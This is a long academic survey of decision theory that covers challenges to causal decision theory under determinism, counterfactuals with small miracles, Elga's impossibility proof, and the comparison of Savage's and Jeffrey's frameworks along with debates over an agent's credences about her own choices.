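Suzie's defence relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if she had acted differently. People hold different things fixed when they make such claims. McNamara illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a high roof, then steps down without jumping. One onlooker thinks that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The first onlooker holds the past fixed, while the second reasons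 backwards from the jump to what must have led to it. Causal decision theorists want the first kind of counterfactual, because jumping wouldn't cause a net to be there.

David Lewis explained in 1979 how to hold the past fixed even if determinism is true. To find out what would have happened if Suzie had taken the other bet, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which she takes it. These worlds match ours exactly until shortly before her choice. Then a "small miracle", an event that violates our laws, leads her to take the other bet. For example, a neuron might fire that did not fire in our world. After that, events follow our laws again.

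Ahmed words P so that the miracle comes too late to affect it. In his exact version, P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws that actually hold, determines that Suzie lowers her hand, which is how she accepts Bet 2. That state, and therefore the truth of P, is the same whichever bet we suppose she takes. This is why CDT prefers Bet 1. But among the worlds CDT considers, Bet 1 wins $10 only where a miracle happens. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 means betting that the laws of nature are about to fail, and Suzie is certain they won't.

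Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that we should keep the laws and let the past vary. On his account, the nearest worlds in which Suzie acts differently obey our laws at all times. Their history is like ours on a large scale but differs microscopically. If she had taken Bet 1 instead of Bet 2, some particles would have been in slightly different places in 10 million BC, and P would have been false. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a version of CDT that uses these counterfactuals gives the answer Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects that the theory then appeals to a kind of dependence that isn't causal.

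One could reply that the ancient state does depend causally on Suzie's choice. Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed the agency theory of causation, on which one event depends causally on another if the two would remain correlated even when a free agent controlled the second. On this theory, Suzie's choice would be a cause of the ancient state that caused it. Ahmed thinks a theory with this result is no longer about causation, because it gives every human action an influence over all the past events that determined that action.

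### Betting on the laws, and on history

Ahmed's second case, Betting on the Laws, also targets counterfactuals with small miracles. A scientist has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L, a deterministic system of laws. She has credence 0.99 in L, say, and cares only about being right. Obviously she should endorse it. But CDT with small miracles permits her to deny it:

1. Suppose she endorses L and is right. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made L false, so she would still have been right.
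2. Suppose she denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. In the nearest world where she endorses it, L is true and the past matches ours. If L were true in our world as well, the same past and the same laws would have led her to endorse it here. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is right.

In each case, if endorsing L would make her right, so would denying it. CDT therefore can't rank endorsing L above denying it, however confident she is.

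Dorr's counterfactuals avoid this result, since the laws would have been the same whatever she wrote. But Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a parallel case, Betting on History. This time the scientist has strong evidence that the universe was once in a particular exact state, and she must endorse or deny that claim. Suppose she endorses it and is right. On Dorr's account, if she had denied it, the past might have been different, and her denial would then have been right too. So CDT again permits her to bet against her own credence. Dorr defends his counterfactuals partly on the ground that people seldom care about the exact microscopic past. That defense may work for ordinary conversation, but it doesn't help someone who is betting on the exact microscopic past.

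Suzie also cannot keep both the past and the laws fixed. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz observes that the facts outside an agent's control are "not closed under logical consequence". Suzie controls neither the distant past nor the laws, but together they entail which bet she takes, and she is supposed to control that.

### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Suzie is making a decision even though she is certain what will follow from each act. Someone offered either one dollar or two is certain of this too, and simply has an easy decision. A better argument from Suzie's certainty is that the table should contain only the two outcomes that determinism allows, −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that CDT doesn't allow her to shorten the table. Before she chooses, she has some credence in P, and CDT uses that credence to evaluate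 Bet 1, so it must give weight to winning $10.

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that by this standard nobody who accepts determinism ever makes a decision. James Joyce tried to avoid this consequence by making whether an agent has a choice depend on how she describes the possible states of the world. On his view, the walker has a real choice if her states are "rain" and "no rain", but not if one of them is "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella". The walker can use the simpler description, but Suzie can't, because her winnings depend on P.

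This makes freedom depend oddly on money. Before Billy arrives, Suzie can choose whether to raise or lower her hand, and it is hard to see how his offer could take that choice away. Sandgren and Williamson also describe a case in which each state rules out just one of three acts:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
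| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts open, so this is a decision even by Joyce's standard. An agent who follows ordinary CDT and is confident enough of state 1 will choose A. But the prize of 100 is available only in the state in which she doesn't choose A. If she chooses B or C, she is sure to get 10. So the reply that there is no decision doesn't cover every case in which CDT goes wrong.

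### Removing outcomes that break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson propose a revision called Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first crosses out any combination of act and state that she knows would violate the laws. For each act, she then adjusts her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as CDT does. Suzie crosses out winning $10 and losing $10. This leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is fallible and could have made a mistake without breaking any law, so the agent crosses out nothing and the theory still recommends two-boxing.

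The theory assigns Suzie's bets the same values as EDT does, so it may seem to be EDT under another name. Sandgren and Williamson answer that she ignores the $10 because trying to win it is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. Slight doubt is a harder problem for their theory. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that P, if true, determines that she takes Bet 2, and equally sure that P, if false, determines that she takes Bet 1. If she may rule out only outcomes that are certain to break a law, she has to consider all four, and the theory recommends Bet 1 even though she is still nearly sure that it will lose. If high confidence is enough to rule an outcome out, the theory needs a threshold, and a tiny change in confidence near it would reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson leave the matter open.

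Selective CDT wasn't designed to handle Betting on the Laws. Williamson and Sandgren's later paper offers two remedies. The first uses impossible worlds to evaluate counterfactuals. On this approach, if the scientist had denied L, the past and the laws would have been just as they are, even though together they rule out her denial. L would still have been true, and she would have been wrong. The second remedy uses only possible worlds but takes the bet to be about the laws of the actual world. If L is true in the actual world, someone who denies it is wrong about that world, even if her denial would have involved a miracle.

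Billy could seemingly stipulate that his bet concerns the laws of whichever world would result from the choice. Williamson and Sandgren reply that anyone unwilling to use impossible worlds can deny that this is a coherent decision. This reply looks uncomfortably like the answer they rejected in Suzie's case.

### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

These repairs deal with one case at a time. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a large family can give the causalist's preferred answer in both of two related problems. The family includes EDT and most versions of CDT, which all value an act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it but differ over what supposing involves.

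Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and let the agent's credence in D be above 1/2. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand now. In the first problem, she raises her hand to bet on D or keeps it down to bet against D, at equal stakes. In the second, she receives a large sum if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Elga thinks a causal decision theorist should want her to bet on D in the first problem and take the bonus in the second, just as she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proof runs roughly as follows:

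1. To recommend the bonus however large the other sum is, a theory must make H at least as probable on the supposition that her hand stays down as on the supposition that she raises it.
2. If her hand stays down and H is true, D is false. So on that supposition, "not D" is at least as probable as H.
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true. So on that supposition, H is at least as probable as D.
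4. Therefore "not D", supposing her hand stays down, is at least as probable as D, supposing she raises it. Betting against D is at least as good as betting on it.

EDT avoids the problem by rejecting the bonus. Elga surveys other solutions, including Boris Kment's proposal to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth beyond the agent's influence. For Bet 1, this means assuming that P is false. Elga doesn't choose between the options, and says he wishes he didn't have to.

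In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that the agent's credences may change as she deliberates. In one of Fusco's examples, a reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that a woman there would stay tonight, and $15 in Secaucus otherwise. Her credence that it forecast she would stay is 0.75, so under CDT staying is worth $7.50 and going to Secaucus $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, so staying looks even better. In a second problem, she has $20 in her bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and she can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is worth $5 more whatever the predictor did, so she becomes confident that she will go.

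She starts both problems with the same credences, but her final credences differ between them. Elga's proof assumes that a single set of credences guides both choices, so Fusco concludes that the proof doesn't rule out an agent who starts with one set and chooses as the causalist wants in each problem. If the woman faces both problems at once, adding their payoffs gives a new problem in which neither act has to be better in every state.

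But steps 2 and 3 also cause a problem in Elga's first case. Suppose the agent has become certain that she will raise her hand and has credence 0.9 in D. Her credence in H must then be at least 0.9. If she holds the past fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, H remains at least that probable, so D is false with probability at least 0.9. Betting against D therefore still looks at least as good as betting on it. Fusco notes that the proof assumes that combinations such as D, H and a lowered hand are impossible even under supposition. To recommend the bet on D, a causal theorist has to give up that assumption or let the past vary, because changing the agent's credences isn't enough.

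### Agents inside structural equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to make such disputes more precise with structural equations, which statisticians use to study causes. Each equation makes one variable a function of others and of an "error term", which represents everything else that affects the variable. Sjölander treats an agent as one setting of all the error terms. Together with the equations, this setting determines the agent's decision theory, her beliefs about the model, her act and her payoff. Each agent is therefore a deterministic system, and probabilities describe a population of agents.

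In this framework, EDT selects the act whose performers have the highest average payoff. CDT selects the act that would give the highest average payoff if an intervention made everyone perform it. The intervention replaces the equation for the act with a fixed value and leaves the error terms unchanged. Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", on which each agent should maximise her estimate of her own payoff under an intervention, instead of the population's average.

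Sjölander compares theories by asking how well a population would do if a policy-maker made everyone follow one of them. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how much the change of theory would affect the prediction, a causal question that defenders of CDT and EDT often leave unstated. Let Δ be the amount by which enforcing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT does better only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000.

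His main examples are Newcomb's problem and a genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, but we can apply the method to Suzie. P becomes a fact about whether the error terms and the equations produce Bet 2. An intervention on her act changes neither the error terms nor P, so it plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. CDT still recommends Bet 1, and so does personal decision theory.

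The policy-maker's test doesn't settle the case either. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and each bet pays $11 more if P is true than if it is false. CDT therefore does better if enforcing it instead of EDT lowers the probability of P by less than 9/11, or about 0.82. If P always matches the resulting act, the probability falls by 1 and EDT does better by $2. If P stays the same, CDT does better by $9. To choose between these assumptions, we have to say whether a population with a different decision theory would have had a different past or would have broken the laws of nature, which is what the original dispute was about.

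### Options without a common background

The causal picture of choice treats an agent's options as different continuations of one situation. We hold fixed everything outside her control, vary the act and compare the results. Determinism creates a problem for this method, because the facts outside her control already entail what she will do. To describe any other option, we have to change one of those facts or accept a contradiction.

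This is compatible with the ordinary claim that acts have effects. An umbrella keeps a walker dry whether we imagine her leaving it behind through a small miracle or through a slight difference in the ancient past, and that is all she needs to know. This reasoning fails when the payoffs depend on the facts we would have to change to imagine a different act. McNamara responds by letting the context of a decision determine which counterfactuals matter. Elga had considered a similar idea and warned that it is hard to state a general rule for decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

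Ahmed would give up the common background. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* discusses both of his cases and ends the chapter with a section on the openness of the past. He suggests that a decision is less like a fork in a road than a choice between roads that were always separate. On this view, Suzie chooses between a world in which P was always true and one in which it was always false. This view fits her bets well, but it also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it won't appeal to anyone who takes both boxes.

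Giving up determinism doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Ahmed imagines laws that leave only a 20 per cent chance that Suzie's act will fail to match the truth or falsity of Q, a proposition about the distant past. The first act matches Q if Q is false, and the second matches it if Q is true. The first pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT prefers the first act because it is $2 better either way. But the first act has an expected return of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, compared with $0.20 for the second. Unlike in the deterministic case, however, Suzie might win $3 without breaking any law. This makes the case much like Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, and those who take both boxes there can consistently choose the first act here.

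## A decision maker who must rank outcomes she thinks impossible

Suzie is certain that Bet 1 can't win her $10, yet causal decision theory makes her give weight to that prize. Leonard Savage's framework, still the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics, has a similar problem that doesn't depend on determinism. It requires an agent to rank courses of action that contradict her beliefs about how the world works.

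### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's framework, a state is a way the world might be in respects that the agent doesn't control. A consequence is something that might happen and that matters to her. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. For the walker, leaving the umbrella at home assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain. She has credences about states and utilities for consequences, and she prefers acts with higher expected utility.

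Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, but Savage derives them from preferences. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can ask whether she would rather win a prize if it rains or win it if it snows. Savage extends this idea to every pair of events. He proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility relative to exactly one probability function.

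The method needs a great many acts. Savage assumes that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences, which John Broome has named the Rectangular Field Assumption. With two states and three consequences, the walker must rank nine acts, although she can perform only the first two in this table:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but burdened | dry but burdened |
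| Leave it | wet | dry with free hands |
| An act she must also rank | dry with free hands | wet |
| Another | wet | wet |

With ten states and ten consequences, Herrmann calculates, there are already ten billion acts.

Describing the consequences more carefully makes the problem worse. One of Savage's axioms requires that the value of a consequence not depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the consequence must be described as "lemonade in hot weather". But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent must rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

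### War, weather and the toss of a coin

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a more alarming example, a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. The agent doesn't believe that a coin can cause either. To take the gamble seriously, Jeffrey wrote, she must entertain "alarming and bizarre hypotheses about the person who is offering the gamble". Doing so changes her credences about war and weather, which the method was supposed to measure.

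Jeffrey was criticising Frank Ramsey's theory, which also uses gambles to measure credences, but Herrmann argues that the criticism applies equally to Savage's. A defender of Savage could reply that the agent only has to imagine the gamble, as she might imagine the events of a novel. But her answers would then show what she prefers in an imagined world where coins start wars, and her credences there might differ from her actual ones.

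Savage's result may not need so many strange acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that Richard Bradley obtained a similar theorem without the Rectangular Field Assumption by adding structure to the things the agent ranks. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's theorem with only two constant acts, meaning acts that have the same consequence in every state.

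Savage's agent also has no credences about what she will do. She has credences only about sets of states, and "I will take the umbrella" describes an act, not a set of states. Spohn and Levi think a deliberating agent should have no such credences. But their absence is strange in someone who regards herself as part of nature, since she and her neighbour can each estimate how likely the other is to take an umbrella.

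### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, turn these complaints into two demands on a model of an agent:

- **Richness.** The model includes every proposition that she can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself.
- **Austerity.** The model includes only events that she thinks are genuinely possible.

Savage's framework is neither rich nor austere, because it leaves out the decision maker's credences about her own acts but includes the coin that starts a war.

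They call the view subjective naturalism because what counts as natural depends on the agent's own beliefs. In his dissertation, Herrmann allows an agent to believe in gods, angels or magic, in which case her model should include them. If she is certain there are no angels, her model should leave them out. She doesn't have to believe in determinism or any particular laws, but she must reason about herself the same way she reasons about everything else. Even logic is relative to her beliefs, so if she hasn't seen the proof of a theorem, her model may include worlds in which the theorem is false.

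This is a weak kind of naturalism, since someone with wildly mistaken beliefs about physics can satisfy it. Herrmann grants that we will eventually want an account that also agrees with our best physics. But the conflict he wants to resolve is between two ways an agent sees herself, and it arises whether or not her physics is correct. Making the requirement relative to the agent's own beliefs also suits the idea of coherence conditions as criticisms, because a critic who wants to show that an agent's attitudes fail by her own standards should not begin by asking her to rank things she considers impossible.

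A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that Savage's framework can be rich if we broaden "state" to include facts about the agent. The commenter is right, but broadening states this way makes austerity harder to achieve. If "she takes the umbrella" is a state, the agent must consider what leaving the umbrella would bring about in a state where she takes it. Suzie's proposition P, that the past caused her to take Bet 2, is a state of this kind, and combining it with Bet 1 produces the $10 that she can't win.

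### A single set of propositions

Jeffrey's own theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, replaces states, consequences and acts with propositions. "It will rain", "I will take the umbrella" and "I will get wet" are all propositions, and the agent can have a credence in each and a preference between any two. The propositions form an algebra, so if A and B belong to it, "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" do too. The agent has to rank these logical combinations (except those she thinks impossible), but she never has to consider a coin that causes a war unless she already thinks there might be one.

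The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true. Each way is weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that Jeffrey needed, and set out its meaning for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). It shows that an agent's preferences fit this formula if they are complete, transitive and continuous and also satisfy two further axioms:

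1. Averaging. Suppose A and B can't both be true. If she prefers A to B, then "A or B" falls strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
2. Impartiality. Suppose A and B can't both be true and she is indifferent between them. Take a third proposition C that is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must remain so when any other proposition of this kind replaces C.

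Averaging is easy to accept, because "A or B" can't be better news than both of the ways it could be true. Impartiality is less obvious. Suppose a traveller equally dislikes a delay caused by snow and a delay caused by a strike, and wants her train to be on time. If she thought the strike more likely than the snow, she would prefer "snow delay or on time" to "strike delay or on time", because the first would give her train a better chance of being on time. So if she is indifferent between the two, she must think the delays equally likely. Impartiality requires every such test to give the same result, whatever outcome is used in place of the train being on time.

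This explanation already assumes that she weighs desirabilities by probabilities, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted this, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, observes that one of Savage's postulates has the same weakness. But impartiality is hard to do without, because averaging alone allows preferences that no pair of probability and value functions can produce, as Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. He left as a challenge the task of finding an interesting theory that replaces impartiality with a weaker condition.

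An agent who always chooses the act with the highest desirability follows EDT. Broome gives an economic version of Newcomb's problem in which this seems to be the wrong rule. A government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public has probably foreseen what it will do. If the public expects expansion, expanding causes inflation and not expanding causes a depression. If the public expects no expansion, expanding raises employment and not expanding leaves things as they are. Expanding is better in either case, but it is bad news, because it suggests that the public expected it and that there will be inflation. Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory may give a sensible account of what it would be better for the government to do, even if it is a poor guide to what the government should do. Herrmann and colleagues likewise separate Jeffrey's framework from the rule of maximizing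 desirability, and note that one can also formulate causal decision theory within that framework.

### A preference that independence seems to forbid

In Jeffrey's theory, each proposition keeps its own probability when we join it to another with "or". This allows preferences that look like violations of independence. Herrmann's example compares war, fine weather and a parcel containing a billion dollars. We can supply some numbers for illustration, and define the three so that no two can happen together:

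| | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| War | −1,000 | 0.001 |
| Fine weather | 10 | 0.5 |
| A fortune | 100 | 0.000001 |

The agent prefers a fortune to fine weather. Now add "or war" to both:

- War or fine weather: (0.001 × −1,000 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.501 ≈ 8
- War or a fortune: (0.001 × −1,000 + 0.000001 × 100) / 0.001001 ≈ −999

She strongly prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or a fortune". If she learned that the first was true, she would be almost certain of fine weather. If she learned that the second was true, she would expect war, because war is a thousand times more likely than the fortune.

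In the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting, adding the same chance of war to both options can't reverse a preference. A lottery with equal chances of war and fine weather is worth −495, and one with equal chances of war and a fortune is worth −450. Savage's framework gives the same ranking if a fair coin determines the result, because under his sure-thing principle a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their consequences differ.

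This agent can prefer a fortune to fine weather, but "war or fine weather" to "war or a fortune", without being incoherent. Independence compares gambles that carry the same chance of war, and for her the chance is about 0.2 per cent in one case and 99.9 per cent in the other. The money pump for independence does not apply either, because it relies on gambles whose chances an outsider has fixed. She can have this preference and still rank the two lotteries as independence requires. A critic therefore has to know what she believes about war before deciding whether her preferences conflict.

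The preferences in Allais's hundred-ticket case are also easier to reconcile with Jeffrey's theory. "I chose L1 and got nothing" and "I chose L3 and got nothing" are different propositions, and the decision maker may find the first worse because choosing L1 meant giving up a guaranteed $2,400. If so, her preferences can fit Jeffrey's formula. A critic would have to argue that this difference shouldn't matter to her, much as Gustafsson has to limit which differences between outcomes a trader may care about.

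Averaging still supports some criticism. Someone who would rather hear "it will rain or snow" than either "it will rain" or "it will snow" welcomes news that she would like less once she learned which to expect, whichever it turned out to be. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a forum post, tries to justify Jeffrey's theory by a generalised Dutch book argument. The resulting version makes fewer assumptions about the algebra but uses nonstandard probability and utility functions.

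### What Jeffrey's theory gives up

Savage's theorem determines an agent's credences uniquely, but Bolker's usually doesn't. Suppose a woman cares only about whether it rains. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Credence in rain | Desirability of rain | Credence in no rain | Desirability of no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Second description | 0.4 | −3 | 0.6 | 2 |

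Both descriptions give the same preferences between all the propositions in her algebra. To get from the first description to the second, we replace each desirability U with U/(1 + U/6) and multiply each probability by 1 + U/6. This preserves the order of the desirabilities. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks rain is more likely than not.

As Broome explains, other theories determine credences more tightly than Jeffrey's because they use preferences between gambles that may be causally impossible. Jeffrey's theory does without these, but it still yields unique credences if desirability has no upper or lower limit, or if we add the agent's own judgements about which propositions are more probable. The lack of uniqueness troubles economists who think that only preferences show up in behaviour. Joyce (1999) calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to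 preferences, so he doesn't mind that preferences alone may not determine unique credences.

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested skipping the theorem and adopting the probability axioms and the desirability formula directly. This is enough for criticising an agent who can tell us her credences, but less useful for studying one that can't report them.

A second drawback is that the algebra must be atomless, which means that every proposition except the impossible one divides into more specific ones. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a consequence, but Broome points out that a swimmer may or may not get cramp, and with cramp may or may not drown. In Jeffrey's theory there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief. If we run out of interesting details, we can always divide a proposition by how a coin would land if someone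 tossed it. But this requires the agent to have preferences about endless sequences of tosses, which is a demanding requirement for anyone with a finite brain. A commenter on the 2025 post similarly asked whether the theory requires a more "theory-laden set of objects" than Savage's does.

Austerity is also awkward for propositions with probability zero. Averaging rules them out, since joining one to A with "or" would leave A's desirability unchanged. Another commenter objected that events with probability zero can happen. If a constant of nature could take any value in a continuous range, each exact value may have probability zero, yet one of them is the true value. The theory loses some richness in such cases, because the agent can have credences about narrow ranges but not about an exact value, even though she can think about one.

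Strict austerity also limits reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. One of the post's authors argued that much of this reasoning is really about the future. Suppose someone enters one of two rooms, finds nothing, and learns that the other held $100. When she says she should have chosen the other room, she may be learning how to choose between similar rooms next time. A commenter replied with a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the agent sees $1 million in one box, she can no longer treat it as possible that the box is empty, so she has no reason to leave the extra $1,000 in the other. A predictor who foresees this will leave the first box empty, and learning for next time doesn't help her if she plays only once.

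The longest exchange concerned the word "today". A woman spends seven days in an experiment, and each day she picks one of two envelopes and then forgets her choice. One envelope contains $100. Its position is random on the first day, and on every later day the money is in the envelope she didn't pick the day before. She has no way to randomise. The commenter argued that she can't have a coherent credence that the money is in envelope 1 today. If her credence is 0.5, she should expect to win $350 over the week by always picking envelope 1, but she could win only on the first day. He concluded that "today" doesn't pick out a proper event. The author replied that the word needs a precise meaning within the model, and that some cases may still be puzzling even then.

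If we grant that "today" has such a meaning, Jeffrey's theory handles the bet quite well. With no memory and no way to randomise, she will presumably pick the same envelope every day. If she gives each day equal weight, her credence that the money is in envelope 1, given that she picks it, is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, and the same holds for envelope 2. She can therefore have credence 0.5 that the money is in envelope 1 and still expect only $50 over the week. The $350 figure leaves out the connection between her pick and the position of the money. Jeffrey's agent can represent that connection because she has credences about her own picks, although the theory does not represent the fact that she controls her picks but not the position of the money.

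## An agent that has to work out what it controls

Savage's and Jeffrey's theories both leave out how an agent works out what she controls. Savage's agent can choose the highest-ranked act available to her, but the theory doesn't explain how she finds out which acts are available. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that an agent can make true if she pleases, and he wrote in 1977 that deliberation includes "identifying your options". But as Herrmann points out, Jeffrey's theory includes no way to identify them, so whoever applies the theory has to supply the list.

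A person at her front door can manage with a list of two options. An agent that counts itself as part of nature has a harder task. Its arm and the weather are both physical things, and it has to work out which of them responds to its decisions.

### What an option is

Even an observer who knows what an agent can do will have trouble listing the agent's options. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a bush of blueberries but thinks they may be poisonous tutsan berries. She can eat a blueberry, but she shouldn't evaluate her choice under the description "I eat a blueberry". Eating a blueberry is almost certainly safe, so the option would look safe even if she were nearly sure that these berries were poisonous. "I eat something" is too vague, because it would also be true if she ate the cracker in her bag.

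"I eat a berry from this bush" has the same fault on a smaller scale, though it seems about right. Schwarz admits he is slightly unsure that his arms work. If we suppose that he raises them, we also suppose that he isn't paralysed, so raising them looks attractive merely because it rules out paralysis.

One remedy is to treat decisions, rather than bodily movements, as the options. Schwarz replies that a person can also be unsure what she has decided, or whether she can decide it. Ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. In Jeffrey's example, an experienced marksman adjusts his stance to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He controls thousands of slightly different postures but couldn't describe what distinguishes them.

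Jeffrey suggested that an option could be a set of probabilities. If a robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a glass wall or a slippery floor will stop it, it has the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But these probabilities have to change when the robot learns more about the floor, and Jeffrey's proposal doesn't explain where they come from.

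Schwarz's solution is to give each of the robot's internal commands a tag that has no meaning of its own. The robot learns from experience that it usually moves left after choosing tag X, though less often on a wet floor. He thinks we should model human choice the same way. This is a good account of how an agent learns what its options will do. But someone still has to specify the commands, and Schwarz concedes that he may have to set aside agents who suspect they can't issue one of them.

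Herrmann wants the list to come from the agent's own beliefs. The agent will then need beliefs about what she is going to do, and some philosophers deny that she can have any while deciding.

### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn argued in 1977 that a person's credence should show in the odds at which she is willing to bet, and that no such odds exist for an act she is choosing. Suppose a woman values staying at home $3 more than going for a walk, and a stranger offers her tickets that pay out if she walks.

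| Price of ticket | Payout if she walks | Price per dollar of payout | Net gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5 | $0.02 | $4.90 | Buys it and walks |
| $1 | $2 | $0.50 | $1 | Declines and stays at home |
| $96 | $100 | $0.96 | $4 | Buys it and walks |

She buys any ticket that earns her more than $3. The price per dollar, which is supposed to reveal her credence, makes no difference.

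Levi reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose she names a number p and receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if she walks and 1 − p² dollars if she doesn't. If the bet were on the weather, she would do best on average by naming her actual credence. But she controls whether she walks, so she can name 0, stay at home and collect the whole dollar. Judging by her bet, her credence that she will walk is 0, although she was supposed to be still deciding whether to.

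Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that the offer changes what it is meant to measure. Before the stranger arrives, the woman may reasonably think she is unlikely to walk. Once she can make $4.90 by walking, she is likely to. Rabinowicz adds that a large enough bet could also change what she will do next week, so Spohn's argument would rule out credences about that too, which Spohn's side usually accepts. James Joyce replies to Levi that the bet reveals what she believes after making up her mind, when everyone agrees that she is certain. These replies seem right, and accepting them requires little change, since we already had reasons not to identify credences with betting odds.

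Spohn also argued that credences about one's present choice serve no purpose. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to get up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. Her judgment is not a reason to stay in bed, nor is it a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her to get up, she would no longer believe it. White accepts this, but he treats whether she can have the credence at all as a separate question, and refers readers to Rabinowicz, Hájek, and Yang Liu and Huw Price. Rabinowicz points out that a credence that serves no purpose may still be harmless. It might even save her effort by letting her spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to take.

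*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which gives these credences a larger role. As an agent in Newcomb's problem becomes more confident that she will one-box, she also becomes more confident that the million is there, and this may change how good each act looks. In Skyrms's model, she raises her credence that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, then evaluates both acts again.

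Let d be the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. For an agent who follows EDT, one-boxing is better by 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars, so she leans towards it while d is above 0.001. But Skyrms assumes that d shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of her choice, because by then she knows the beliefs and desires that produce it and would learn little more from the act. Once d falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and she leans back. She can therefore stop deliberating where d is 0.001, without becoming certain of what she will do. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds that EDT then agrees with CDT in more cases. In his models, the two theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

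### Being certain before deciding

Levi had another argument, which doesn't depend on bets. He thought rules of rational choice are useful to an agent only if they sometimes reject an option she could have taken.

1. If an agent is certain that she will choose rationally, she gives credence 0 to every act that she judges worse than another.
2. An act to which she gives credence 0 is not open to her.
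3. Only the best acts are therefore open to her, and the rules reject nothing.

Frederic Schick showed that she doesn't even have to believe she is rational, as long as she knows which rule she follows.

Joyce rejects the second step. He argues that an agent controls the evidence about her own acts, because her certainty that she will stay at home lasts only as long as she doesn't change her mind. Hájek similarly says that someone who is certain she will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Herrmann objects that both replies give the agent a power she is certain she will never use. A model that includes this power violates austerity, the requirement that a model contain only what the agent thinks possible.

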